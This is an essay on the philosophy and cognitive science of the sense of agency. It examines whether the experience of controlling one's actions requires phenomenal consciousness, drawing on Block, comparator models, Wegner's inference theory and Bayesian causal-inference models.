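# Does the sense of agency require phenomenal consciousness?

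## What is the sense of agency, and how could it depend on consciousness?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People normally have it when they reach for a cup, steer a car or ring a doorbell, though most notice it only when something goes wrong. The term is fairly recent, but Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, traces the first discussion of a specific experience of agency to the French philosopher Maine de Biran, and thinks that much nineteenth-century writing on "the will" was about the same thing. Neuropsychology later gave the topic its modern form. Some patients with frontal lobe damage make hand movements that feel involuntary to them, and some people with psychosis feel that an outside force causes their actions. Findings like these turned researchers away from the metaphysics of the will and towards the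 computational question of how a brain works out whether an event came from its own action or from some other cause.

A system might answer that question correctly every time and still feel nothing. Philosophers call a state *phenomenally conscious* when there is something it is like for a subject to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Asking whether the sense of agency requires phenomenal consciousness raises at least three questions, one of which is trivial.

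### A key press and a tone

In a well-known 2002 experiment by Haggard and his colleagues, a person presses a key and a tone sounds 250 milliseconds later. Button-and-tone tasks like this one have dominated laboratory research on agency. Even this simple case involves a fact, a feeling, a judgment and a bodily experience, which people easily confuse with one another.

Whether a person caused the tone by pressing the key depends on the wiring between the key and the loudspeaker, not on the person's state of mind. Suppose the experimenter has secretly disconnected the key, and a computer happens to play the tone just after the press. The person may wrongly feel that they made the sound, which Haggard calls a false positive. In a false negative, someone does cause the tone but doesn't feel responsible for it. A "helping hands" experiment produced false positives. Participants kept their own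 arms still while another person's hands appeared where theirs would normally be. They also heard instructions announcing each movement in advance, and they reported a good deal of agency over movements they had not made.

Agency and the sense of agency therefore do not always occur together, and perhaps they occur separately in more cases than these errors suggest. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, treats the minimal conditions for simple forms of agency separately from conscious agency, which allows for creatures that act without any experience of acting.

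*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) distinguishes two levels of the subjective sense of agency. The *feeling of agency* is an automatic, non-conceptual registration of whether one is the agent. The *judgment of agency* is a belief about who initiated the movement. Any feeling of agency is already present when the tone sounds. The judgment comes when the experimenter asks "Did you do that?", and it can draw on whatever the person knows, such as that nobody else is in the room or that the computer sometimes plays tones by itself. Someone who learns that the key is disconnected will withdraw the judgment, though the next tone may still feel like theirs. Explicit judgments of agency are fairly rare in ordinary life. Haggard remarks that the question can seem bizarre when there is no other possible agent, and that law courts are the main place where people ask it seriously.

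Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, distinguished the sense of agency from the *sense of ownership*, the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that my body is the one moving. In voluntary action the two coincide and are hard to tell apart. They separate when a physician lifts the arm of a patient, who feels their own arm going up but does not feel that they are raising it. Similarly, if the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down on the key, the finger still feels like the participant's own, but the experimenter is doing the pressing.

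People can also feel agency over something without feeling ownership of it. They feel that they control the tone, though nobody experiences it as part of their body. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, give the example of a driver who feels in control of a car, and they conclude from a large experimental literature that each experience can occur without the other.

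The case is also ambiguous because the person might feel in control of the press or of the tone. They could in principle feel in control of the press but not the tone. According to Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, researchers often conflate the two, and the standard experiments all concern control over outside events, even when they are meant to test a theory of bodily movement.

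### Two meanings of "conscious"

The word "consciousness" is also unclear. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that it covers different concepts, and that people reason badly when they start an argument with one and finish it with another. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity, and instead gives examples, such as having a pain or the difference between hearing a sound from the left and hearing it from the right. A state is access-conscious if its content is available to use as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. Block treats availability for speech as the least important of these, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

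Block's best-known illustration starts from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet reliably guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. They guess only when prompted and cannot reason from what they have picked up, so on the usual reading they lack both phenomenal and access consciousness of the line. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself. He simply finds that he knows there is a line, and he can talk about it and act on it, but he insists that he doesn't see it. His visual state is access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. For the opposite case, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, the person experienced the noise all along but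 gained access to it only at noon.

Both concepts apply to the key and the tone. The person's information that they made the tone is access-conscious if they can mention it, apologise for the noise, or press again because they want another one. It is phenomenally conscious if making the tone feels different to them from hearing an identical tone made by somebody else. We can also imagine an agentive version of the superblindsighter. Every time she presses the key, she immediately and correctly knows "that was me", but nothing about the pressing or the tone feels like her doing. She makes true judgments of agency without any experience of agency. Block cautions that the superblindsighter's *thought* about the line may well have a phenomenal character of its own, even though the perceptual state behind it has none. Similarly, thinking "that was me" might feel like something to the key-presser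 even if she has no experience of agency.

Block claims only that such cases are conceivable, and says he does not know whether any actual case of access without experience exists. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, replied that the examples do not show one kind of consciousness occurring without the other, and that on some contestable but not implausible readings the two concepts refer to the same psychological phenomenon. Clark, in *Access and Qualia*, makes a narrower claim that in at least one kind of case, we cannot conceive of the experience being absent once the facts about access are in place. If either of them is right about agency, the woman who merely knows that she pressed the key is not a coherent possibility, at least once we specify everything she can do with that knowledge.

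### Two ingredients

To register that they sounded the tone, a person plausibly needs a *causal representation*, an internal state with the content that this press produced that tone. But a bystander watching someone else press the key can represent the same connection, so the person also needs an *ownership predicate*, the part of the representation that assigns the press to the system itself. Together, they give the content *my press produced that tone*.

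Haggard's account has rough counterparts for both. He describes the core computation behind the sense of agency as a form of causal inference. He also reports a philosophical view on which the brain represents actions in a format that is neutral between agents, so that a further "who-system" has to attribute each action to oneself or to another person. Signals from the motor system, or from the body's sense of its own position, would supply the who-system with its evidence. (A leading proposal about where the evidence comes from is the comparator, a process that checks predicted sensory feedback against actual feedback.)

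The ownership predicate is different from Gallagher's sense of ownership, despite the similar names. When the physician lifts the patient's arm, the patient has a sense of ownership for the movement, but an accurate ownership predicate would assign the *action* to the physician. The predicate is also representational content, and its definition doesn't imply that anyone feels it.

These two ingredients might be enough for a sense of agency. Haggard takes the experience to be mainly about a relation between an action and an outcome, and the ingredients supply that relation and specify the agent. But a computer's log file might also record that this machine sent a command and that a tone followed, and few people would credit the log file with an experience. A defender of the proposal can fairly answer that nothing in the machine uses that record, whereas a person's representation shapes what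 they do next. The proposal then depends less on what the representation is about and more on what the system does with it.

### Three readings of the requirement

The claim that the sense of agency requires consciousness can mean any of the following:

1. *The definitional reading.* A sense of agency is an experience, so anything that has one has an experience.
2. *The functional reading.* A representation of one's own agency cannot do its work unless it is conscious.
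3. *The insufficiency reading.* A causal representation and an ownership predicate, however complete, leave the experience out.

The definitional reading is true given the definition at the head of this section, and we learn nothing from it about brains, insects or machines. Ordinary English doesn't require this definition. When people speak of a pigeon's sense of direction, they mean an ability and imply nothing about how navigation feels to the pigeon. Someone who used "sense of agency" in that way would just be using the words differently.

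The functional reading is a substantive claim, and assessing it requires specifying which functions it covers. Some of them look undemanding. Synofzik and colleagues point out that crickets distinguish sensory events they produce themselves from those with an outside source, and that crickets probably have no concepts. This is suggestive but not decisive evidence against the functional reading, because nobody has established that crickets feel nothing. Human motor control offers a better test. Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, argues that experimenters have not shown that their results are more probable if motor comparisons produce a distinctive feeling than if the comparisons are largely unconscious.

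Carruthers (2014), in *What makes us conscious of our own agency*, takes a position in between. He holds that a representation of one's own agency normally accompanies action and is normally unconscious, becoming conscious when the person needs it. Only the conscious representation lets a person notice that an expected feeling is missing, because they can't notice the absence of something they were never aware of. If Carruthers is right, the functional reading fails for most of what the representation does and may hold for the rest.

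Even for the remainder, there is the question of which kind of consciousness is required. To say "I made that tone", a person almost trivially needs access to the information, but it does not follow that they need the experience. Block's criticism of the blindsight literature applies here. Thirsty blindsight patients do not reach for a glass of water in their blind field, and several writers had concluded from this that experience serves to make information available for action. But these patients lack access as well as experience, and the missing access would explain their behaviour by itself. Block allows that the missing experience may cause the missing access, but he objects to assuming that it does.

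The insufficiency reading is about whether the two ingredients are enough for a sense of agency, regardless of the functions they perform. Block's general view supports this reading, since he holds that phenomenal properties are distinct from any cognitive, intentional or functional property, and the ingredients are entirely representational and functional. A functionalist, who thinks that a state's being conscious consists in how a system uses it, has no reason to accept the reading.

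So someone can accept the definitional reading and reject the other two. Such a person reserves the words "sense of agency" for an experience. They add that much of the time the representation *my press produced that tone* does its job unfelt, and that when it is rich enough and the rest of the mind can draw on it, there is nothing more to the experience of control than that. The position is consistent, but it carries a debt. If the ingredients sometimes operate without any experience, then the bare ingredients are *not* sufficient, and the functionalist has to say what the unfelt instances lack. The obvious candidate is availability to reasoning and report. An opponent will say that availability is a third ingredient, smuggled in under the word "complete", and that the original pair has failed. I̶t̶ 

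is a reasonable complaint, and the reply to it has to come from an account of what makes any representation conscious.

The reverse combination is just as consistent. Someone can hold that the representation performs all its functions without experience, and that performing them is therefore not enough for a feeling of control.

### One term, several uses

These distinctions matter more because researchers use the term in different ways. Mylopoulos and Shepherd, in *Agentive Phenomenology*, collect definitions from psychology and philosophy and find that they refer to different things. Haggard and Chambon define the sense of agency as an experience of control. Jeannerod defines it as the ability to identify oneself as the agent of a behaviour or thought. In 2008, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen defined it as the registration that we initiate our own actions. Carruthers notes that the term has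 widened to include judgments of agency as well as feelings.

By "sense of agency", philosophers mostly mean an experience, while psychologists often mean an ability or a computation. Suppose a roboticist adopts Jeannerod's definition and builds a robot that reliably picks out the tones it has caused. By that definition, the robot has a sense of agency. A philosopher who defines the sense of agency as an experience will say that nobody has shown that the robot has one. If the two agree about how the robot works and how it performed in the test, they disagree only about what the term means, unless the roboticist also claims that the robot feels in control or the philosopher claims that it could not.

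Gallagher, in *Multiple aspects in the sense of agency*, sees good reason to seek a clear consensus on the term "sense of agency", because so many of the studies are interdisciplinary. Mylopoulos and Shepherd would rather replace it with more precise vocabulary. A less drastic remedy is to keep the term for the experience and to speak of a representation of one's own agency when discussing only a computation. This requires some care with the psychological literature, which can shift from "registration" to "experience" within a single sentence. Synofzik and colleagues, for example, introduce the experience of agency as the registration that I am the initiator of my actions, though a cricket may well register that it initiates its own.

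## How does a mind register that it caused something?

A cricket solves a problem of causal inference when it distinguishes the sensory events it produces from those it doesn't, and so does a person who knows that pressing the key made the tone. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several procedures for solving this problem, which differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use evidence from the motor system, some use the person's own thoughts, and the more recent ones use several sources at once.

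### Prediction and comparison

When the eyes turn, the image of the world sweeps across the retina, yet the world seems to stay still. In Haggard's summary, the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the command to move the eyes is also used to predict how the image will move. The predicted motion cancels the actual motion before it reaches awareness, leaving only motion with an outside source.

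The comparator model, which Chris Frith and his colleagues put forward around 2000, applies the same idea to the rest of the body. For the key press it works like this:

1. The person has a goal, which specifies a target position: finger down on the key.
2. The motor system works out a command, the pattern of muscle contractions that should get the finger there, and sends it to the muscles.
3. A duplicate of the command, the *efference copy*, stays in the brain.
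4. A forward model, which is an internal model of how the body responds to commands, turns the copy into a prediction of the coming sensory feedback. With practice the prediction can include the tone.
5. The actual feedback arrives, and the comparator subtracts it from the prediction.
6. If nothing is left over, the system attributes the event to itself. If there is a remainder, something else probably had a hand in it.

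A motor system could work without the prediction by waiting for feedback, comparing the finger's position with the goal, and sending corrected commands until the two match. But such a system reacts slowly to its own errors, which leaves the animal vulnerable, as Moore (2016) explains in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*. So we have reasons, independent of the comparator model, to think that the brain makes these predictions. The model only has to add that the brain also uses one of the comparisons to determine who did what.

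The comparison is at least suited to detecting what a person has caused, because sensing alone cannot separate self-made events from others, and only a person's own actions are predictable from that person's motor commands. Carruthers makes this point in *A Metacognitive Model of the Feeling of Agency over Bodily Actions* and adds some evidence that people's feeling of agency drops when experimenters unexpectedly alter the feedback from their movements. On this model, delusions of control, in which patients feel that an outside force moves them, result from faulty predictions.

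However, when an action goes exactly to plan, the subtraction yields zero. Haggard asks how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control, given the general assumption that conscious experiences accompany some neural signal. The subtraction also seems to remove too much. Someone who makes a soufflé still tastes it, and may well celebrate, even though the taste is exactly what they intended.

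One possible reply is that there is little positive experience to explain. In *From action intentions to action effects*, Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) observe that we rarely have an intense experience of agency but clearly recognise its failures, and that one might even say we notice our authorship only when something falsifies it. A comparator that outputs zero during success and a non-zero value during failure fits that description well. But it does not explain cases like the soufflé, where people plainly enjoy having brought something about.

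Another reply is that, on Carruthers's description, the comparison produces a representation of whether prediction and feedback match, so a success yields a signal with the content "match". This supplies the missing signal, but a match alone isn't enough for a sense of agency. Someone sitting with their hands in their lap predicts no feedback from movement and receives none, so the two match, but the person doesn't feel that they have done anything. To attribute an event to itself, the system also needs a record that it sent a command. The subtraction in the comparator model produces neither this record nor the match signal by itself.

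### Inference from a thought

Haggard has another worry about comparators, which is that people sometimes conclude "I did that" after the fact, by the same reasoning they apply to any other event. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner built a whole theory on this kind of reasoning. According to his theory of apparent mental causation, people feel that they are the author of an action when they infer that one of their own thoughts caused it. Carruthers (2010), in *A problem for Wegner and colleagues' model of the sense of agency*, sets out the three conditions for the inference:

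- *Priority*: the thought seems to come before the action.
- *Consistency*: the thought fits the action. Wanting a drink does not fit sitting down to work.
- *Exclusivity*: the thought is the only apparent cause.

Exclusivity explains why a person's feeling of opening a door vanishes as soon as another cause appears. For example, they may start to pull the door and find that it swings much faster than they intended because somebody is pushing from the other side.

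Wegner and Wheatley tested the theory in 1999 with a task they called "I Spy". The participant and a confederate, whom the participant took for another volunteer, both held a small board that sat on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of toys, including a dinosaur and a swan. After 30 seconds the participant heard music through headphones, the cue to stop the cursor within a few seconds. The headphones also played the names of objects. On most trials the participant could stop wherever they liked. On four trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, and the participant heard that toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

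Participants then rated each stop from 0 (they had merely allowed it to happen) to 100 (they had intended it). Carruthers reports that ratings averaged around 56 when participants had made the stop themselves. Ratings for forced stops were about the same when the name came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, but significantly lower when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley considered whether participants had been trying to steer towards the named toy. Participants said they had looked for it, but they showed no tendency to stop on it when they were free to do so.

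Priority and consistency would predict this pattern. A word heard just before the stop seems like a thought that caused it, while a word heard afterwards comes too late. Exclusivity would explain why even the free stops scored only in the fifties, since participants believed that someone else was always helping to steer. But participants rated their *intention*, which on Wegner's theory is an input to the inference, while the sense of agency is its output. The question may therefore have measured the input instead of the output. Carruthers adds that asking about intentions could itself make people more likely to infer an intention.

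In a later experiment by Aarts, Custers and Wegner, participants pressed a key to stop a square moving around a ring of positions, saw where it stopped, and were asked directly how much control they had felt. The computer had in fact fixed the stopping point. Participants gave higher ratings of control if the computer had flashed that position just beforehand for about 34 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. The increase was as large as when they had consciously aimed for the position. This suggests that the "thought" need not be conscious, which is a problem for the view that consciousness has to enter at this stage. But the evidence is shaky, because a replication by Jones and colleagues suggested that the effect is specific to women.

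Carruthers's main objection is that some people seem to have a sense of agency without being able to make the inference. Montgomery and Lightner had three- and four-year-olds copy a picture of, say, a ball, and then watch the experimenter turn the drawing into a clock. The great majority correctly said that the experimenter had made the final picture. But when asked what they had been *trying* to draw, they tended to say the clock. These children kept track of who did what but got their own intentions wrong. Carruthers argues that if they don't know their intentions, they can't be inferring that their intentions caused their actions.

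The children might instead have known their intentions at the time and misremembered them a minute later. When a reader raised this under Carruthers's blog post *Do we elicit a sense of agency by inferring that our intentions cause actions?*, Carruthers conceded that it was a reasonable worry. He wished he had used apes as his example, since some of them recognise themselves in mirrors but seem to lack knowledge of their own mental states. Wegner could also say that exclusivity gives the right answer here, since a child who wrongly believes she wanted a clock has still just watched somebody else draw one. And she could name the artist because she saw who was holding the pencil, whatever she felt.

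The evidence from autism is a bit better, because part of it doesn't rely on memory. Williams and Happé tapped children's knees to trigger the reflex and asked whether they had meant to move their leg. About 68% of the autistic children correctly said no, against about 96% of the comparison group. In another task, children moved a hidden mouse and had to find the one square on the screen that followed it. The autistic children did as well as the others, and both groups found it easier when they moved the mouse themselves than when the experimenter moved it under their hand. The evidence is still limited because most autistic children do recognise their own intentions, and nobody had checked whether the children who failed the first kind of test did well on the second.

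The objection probably doesn't refute Wegner by itself, but it makes it doubtful that every instance of the sense of agency comes from an inference about one's own mind.

### Several cues at once

A pure comparator has the opposite problem, because it gives no reason to expect the agency that participants felt in the "helping hands" experiment. They felt some agency over another person's arm movements, although they had sent no command to move and so presumably had no motor prediction to match. The feeling was weak, with an average rating of 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

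Both kinds of evidence may contribute to the sense of agency. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen proposed in 2008 that the mind collects many cues to agency, from motor predictions to background beliefs, and weights each by its reliability. Haggard describes a result that fits this view, involving *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. When a tone was likely to follow a key press, people perceived the press as shifted towards the tone even on trials where no tone came, so a prediction must have produced the shift. When the tone was less likely, the shift appeared only on trials where the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed the perceived time of an action that was already over.

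The original proposal gave no rule for how the brain chooses the weights. Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi (2019), in *Synthetic agency*, look for one in Bayesian cue integration. In its textbook form, each cue's weight is proportional to one divided by the variance of its noise, so a cue with twice the spread gets a quarter of the weight. Prior knowledge also influences the result. If the tone is faint and the room is loud, the person should rely more on what they felt in their finger and what they already believed about the key.

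Carruthers once objected that a theory with freely adjustable weights could fit any result. He thinks later versions have largely answered the objection, but he prefers a model with two cues. The first, *smoothness*, is how well the feedback matches the motor prediction, which is the comparator's old output. The second, *outcome*, is how well the result matches what the person intended. The feeling of agency is strong when both matches are good and weaker when either is poor. Carruthers calls the model metacognitive because the feeling is a representation that monitors other processes in the same mind, much as a feeling of knowing monitors memory.

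This account explains "Helping hands" by one good cue, the match between intention and outcome. Hearing "wave hello" automatically prompts an intention to wave, which the participant suppresses, but the arms in view wave anyway. The comparator contributes little or nothing. The explanation is neat, but it assumes that a suppressed intention counts as much as one that a person acts on.

The better evidence comes from a video game that Janet Metcalfe and her colleagues designed. Players moved a cursor from side to side to catch falling X's and avoid O's, or the other way round. Adding random jitter to the cursor reduced players' ratings of control even though they still caught most of their targets, as the comparator model predicts. In another condition, called "magic", the experimenters secretly counted a target as caught if it passed within about half a centimetre of the cursor. Hit rates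 rose by 27% and ratings of control rose by 7%. On a pure comparator model, the ratings should have stayed level or fallen, because the game no longer behaved as players had learned to expect. On the two-cue model, the better results raise the rating, but the cursor's unfamiliar behaviour limits the increase.

In another version, targets exploded on either all hits or three-quarters of them. Missing explosions lowered the ratings even when players were told to ignore the explosions, and lowered the ratings further when the aim of the game was to explode the targets. The sensory mismatch was the same in both cases, so the extra drop must have come from failing to achieve a goal.

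If goals explain so much, motor prediction may contribute nothing to the sense of agency. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the two explanations lead to different results. Sixteen participants in each of two experiments made a quick pen stroke on a tablet to send an invisible cursor into a target area, while a cloak hid their arm. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. If agency depends on motor prediction, red after an accurate stroke and green after a poor one should both feel wrong, because the feedback contradicts the motor command. If agency depends on goals, participants should feel in control whenever the target turns green, however their arm moved.

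The ratings followed the colour. In the first experiment the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another, favoured the goal model by more than 10 to the power of 116. Ratings were, if anything, slightly lower when the feedback agreed with the movement. Schreiner and colleagues widened the range of misses in their second experiment, in case people who couldn't see their arm had been unable to tell a narrow hit from a narrow miss and so had no precise prediction for the colour to violate. They report the same overall result. A defender of two cues can still say that hiding the arm and the cursor removed most of the information the smoothness cue relies on. But Schreiner and colleagues argue that goals can explain the effect of a jittery cursor too, because players also have goals about how the cursor should move, and jitter frustrates those. A single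 comparison between goal and result might then replace both of Carruthers's cues. At the moment it seems safer to say that whether people got what they wanted affects their ratings than to say that the efference copy does.

### Causation as a probability

The cue theories all treat agency as something the mind estimates from uncertain evidence. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for such estimates, and a small example with invented numbers shows what it does. Suppose that, before hearing anything, a person takes the probability that her press will be the cause of whatever happens next to be 0.7. If her press is the cause, a tone at about this moment has a probability of 0.9. If it isn't, the probability of hearing one anyway is 0.2. She hears the tone. The probability that she caused it is then

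(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

The result depends heavily on her prior. If she had started at 0.1, perhaps because someone had told her the key was broken, the same tone would have brought her only to 0.33.

Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019), in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, apply this reasoning to the timing of a press and a tone. They adapted a model of ventriloquism, where the audience hears the voice coming from the dummy because the brain infers a common source for the sound and the moving mouth. In their model, the press happens at 0 milliseconds and the tone at 250, but the observer has only noisy signals about both. Each signal arrives with a delay the observer doesn't know about and with random jitter that follows a bell curve. The observer considers two hypotheses. If the press caused the tone, the tone should follow after a typical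 interval, which the model sets at 230 milliseconds with a jitter of 10. If it didn't, the two times are unrelated. The model also includes a prior probability that the press is the cause.

Once the observer infers that one event caused the other, it adjusts both time estimates to bring the gap closer to 230 milliseconds, moving the estimate for the noisier signal further. This produces binding when the signals arrive more than 230 milliseconds apart, and the reverse when they arrive closer together. The reverse occurred in one condition of the 2002 experiment by Haggard's team, in which a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the finger twitch involuntarily. People placed the twitch earlier, and the tone later, than when each occurred alone. In the model, this happens because people register the twitch late, so the signals arrive only about 182 milliseconds apart and the observer lengthens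 the estimated gap towards 230.

The fit is looser than it first appears. Legaspi and Toyoizumi chose 230 milliseconds from the range that produces both effects, 182 to 259. With their values, the formulas give average shifts of roughly 13 milliseconds for the voluntary press and 15 for the tone, whereas Haggard's team measured 15 and 46, so only the press fits. Legaspi and Toyoizumi describe the replication as qualitative, which seems fair. They also make a riskier prediction. On each trial the observer either detects causation and adjusts the times or does neither, so where detection is uncertain, the perceived intervals should fall into two clusters.

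For the sense of agency itself, they propose a quantity called the *confidence in the causal estimate*, or CCE. Write σ₁ for the jitter of the press signal, σ₂ for that of the tone signal, σ₃ for that of the causal interval, and σ for √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²). Their formula then amounts to

CCE = [σ / (2π σ₁ σ₂ σ₃)] × p,

where p is the ordinary posterior probability that the press caused the tone, the same kind of number as the 0.91 above. To find p, start from the odds:

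p / (1 − p) = [prior / (1 − prior)] × [T / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Here d is the difference between the observed interval and the 230 milliseconds expected under causation, and T is the width of the time window, 250 milliseconds. The posterior falls as the observed interval gets further from the expected one.

CCE differs from p because it multiplies p by a factor that grows as the signals become more precise. If the observer's beliefs are pictured as a landscape over all possible pairs of press time and tone time, the posterior p is the total volume of the part that represents causation, and CCE is the height of that part's highest point. More precise signals gather the same volume into a narrower, taller peak. Legaspi and Toyoizumi want CCE to depend on precision because they think the sense of agency should reflect confidence about when things happened as well as about what caused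 what.

A person who is two-thirds sure that she made the tone can have a higher CCE than one who is 90% sure. With the fitted values for a voluntary press (jitters of 66 and 72 milliseconds and a prior of 0.9) and perfect timing, p is about 0.90 and CCE about 0.00030. (CCE is a density per squared millisecond, so its values are meaningful only relative to each other.) If both signals were twice as precise, p would rise only to 0.95, while CCE would more than double, to 0.00063. If the prior were then lowered to 0.5, p would fall to 0.67, but CCE would still be about 0.00045.

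This looks odd if CCE measures how strongly someone believes that they caused the outcome. It looks less odd if CCE measures a feeling, which might well depend more on how precise the signals are than on how probable causation is. Legaspi and Toyoizumi do use CCE to model the feeling of agency, and they model the *judgment* of agency by comparing CCE with the corresponding peak for "not caused". But that comparison also uses the heights of the peaks, and it can favor "caused" even when causation is improbable. In their control condition, where people heard only a click from the magnetic stimulator and the prior for causation was 0.1, perfect timing gives a posterior of about 0.09, yet the rule still gives "caused" as the judgment.

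Intention does not appear in any of these formulas. The fitted prior for causation is 0.9 for the involuntary twitch, exactly as for the voluntary press, and CCE is lower for the twitch only because its signal is noisier. In a 2019 interview with RIKEN, the Japanese institute where both authors work, Legaspi concluded that a sense of agency may not strictly need an intention, if reliable signals arrive when they should. The model therefore predicts that reducing the noise in the sensory signals from an artificially triggered movement would increase people's sense of agency over its effects. The experiment is worth doing because many theorists would expect the opposite.

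### What the representation contains

By the end of the calculation, the observer in Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model has the following:

- an estimate of when the action happened, and how noisy that signal is
- the same for the outcome
- an expected interval between them if the action is the cause, and how much it varies
- a prior probability that the action causes the outcome
- a verdict on whether it did so this time, with a degree of confidence

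Together these make a fairly complete causal representation, but they don't specify whose action it was. The model's conclusion is that *the press* caused the tone, on the assumption that the press signal comes from the observer's own body. Legaspi and Toyoizumi note that CCE does not involve attributing the event to any outside agent, even when a magnetic pulse moved the finger. The comparator comes closer to identifying whose action it was, because only the system that sent a command has the efference copy.

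The list doesn't include experience either. Every entry is a time, a spread, a probability or a yes-or-no judgment, and a spreadsheet could compute CCE from a column of press times and a column of tone times. Legaspi and Toyoizumi link CCE to feeling in a separate step, by postulating that it may indicate the feeling of agency. That could well be true, but it doesn't follow from the equations. The same goes for earlier models. Carruthers points out that standard explanations list the mental representations and computations that cause the sense of agency, then treat the sense of agency as another representation in the chain.

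Tramacere (2021), in *A causal view of the sense of agency*, draws a much tighter link between causal representation and awareness. She holds that awareness of action arises when a person represents their own action as causing an effect, and that researchers can credit a person with this awareness wherever they can show such a representation. She requires more than behaviour that fits the causal facts, since an animal could exploit a causal connection without representing it. But the only further thing she requires is a representation, and the Bayesian observer has one.

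The equations have no term for experience, but this does not show that experience is something over and above what they describe. The ventriloquism model has no term for what it is like to hear a voice, yet people in the audience hear one. A functionalist would expect any correct theory of an experience to lack such a term, because on that view the theory describes the experience in other words. The mathematics is equally compatible with functionalism and its denial.

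## What does marking an action as one's own add?

Legaspi and Toyoizumi assume in their model that the press is the observer's own. A brain that also tracks other people's presses may have to work out which ones are its own.

### The "who" system

Brain scans show that some of the same areas of cortex are active when people perform an action and when they watch somebody else perform it. The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues took this as evidence that the brain represents actions in an agent-neutral format, and proposed a separate "who" system that assigns each action to someone. The output of this system would be the ownership predicate. De Vignemont and Fourneret reviewed the case for such a system in 2004.

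The scans support only part of this. The overlap is partial, and the areas outside it could already carry the information about who acted, in which case the brain never has a neutral representation. A case where the attribution changes but the visible action doesn't would be better evidence. *First Person Awareness of Agency* (Bermúdez, 2018) describes one, from an experiment by Chloé Farrer and her colleagues. Participants wore a glove and tapped alternately with their index and middle fingers while a screen showed them their own hand, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds late. The experimenters told them, falsely, that the video would sometimes switch to another person doing the same task. Over 150 seconds, participants switched several times between attributing the taps to themselves and attributing them to someone else.

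These people knew throughout what the hand was doing and what the goal was, and only their answer about who was acting varied. We would expect this if the mark is a separate piece of content, although people who expect a switch may just be guessing when it comes. Bermúdez offers an explanation that needs no dedicated system, which is that the delay made it hard for participants to see whether their own movements were achieving the goal, so they could not monitor how well they were carrying out their intention.

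It's also unclear how often the question of who performed an action comes up. Farrer (2008) distinguishes being aware of performing an action, which doesn't raise that question, from inferring who performed an action that one perceives. Someone who reaches for a cup in an empty kitchen probably does only the first. An animal that never represented anyone else's actions could do without marking any as its own, since every action it represented would be its own.

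In *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, Mylopoulos argues that we attribute actions to ourselves by default. On this view, an intention to act automatically produces a first-personal thought, roughly "I am pressing the key". Sensory feedback can disrupt this thought but plays no part in producing it. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people flex a wrist whenever they like and then report when they became aware of moving. On average they give a time 86 milliseconds before their muscles become active, which is too early for feedback from the movement. But when experimenters magnetically stimulated the frontal cortex 200 milliseconds after the movement, the reported time shifted later by about 9 milliseconds. Mylopoulos replies that even the shifted reports fell about 41 milliseconds before the movement. This is true, but if later events can alter the reports at all,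 it's hard to be confident that the reports aren't off by 41 milliseconds.

A second source of evidence is the case of Ian Waterman, who lost nearly all sense of touch and limb position from the neck down after a viral illness at 19. In one study he narrated a cartoon while blindfolded. After 20 seconds and fourteen gestures, he remarked that he was starting to use his hands. Carruthers infers that Waterman had no sense of agency over gestures he couldn't see, and that he made the remark because he knew what he intended. Mylopoulos answers that people often fail to notice automatic gestures, and that awareness of acting might rest on just this knowledge of one's intentions. The case doesn't seem to decide between them, since they agree about what Waterman knew and disagree about whether to call it a sense of agency.

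### "My arm" and "my doing"

In *my press produced that tone*, "my" can mean either that the movement happened in my body or that the action was my doing. This is roughly Gallagher's distinction between ownership and agency. Tsakiris (2010) adds that the sense of owning one's body is normally continuous, whereas the sense of agency attaches to self-generated actions and the outside events they cause. For example, a hand resting on a table remains mine in the first sense even while I'm not doing anything with it.

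When a physician lifts a patient's arm, only the first reading applies, and the patient recognizes this. In *anarchic hand syndrome*, which often follows damage to the supplementary motor area in the frontal lobe, the hand opposite the damage performs complex movements that the patient doesn't experience as their own actions. One patient said that of course they knew they were doing it, but "It just doesn't feel like me." This person seems to have the judgment of agency without the feeling. The judgment might not be very significant, though, because anyone who sees that a hand is attached to their own arm can work out that they are, in some sense, moving it.

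Mylopoulos uses the syndrome to argue against the comparator model. The hand reaches for objects accurately and grasps them well, so there can't be much mismatch between the motor system's predictions and the feedback, and on this model the patient should feel in control. Carruthers's two-cue model explains the syndrome better, because what the hand does doesn't match anything the patient meant to do.

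People with *delusions of control* attribute their actions to somebody else. One patient complained, "My grandfather hypnotized me and now he moves my foot up and down." The patient still calls it "my foot" but attributes the movement to the grandfather. Carruthers points out that such patients don't typically say they lack a sense of agency. Researchers infer the lack from the attribution to another agent, assuming that a delusion is an attempt to explain an odd experience. If the movement weren't marked as the patient's own, that would at best explain why the patient doesn't claim it, not why they attribute it to a grandfather or a spirit.

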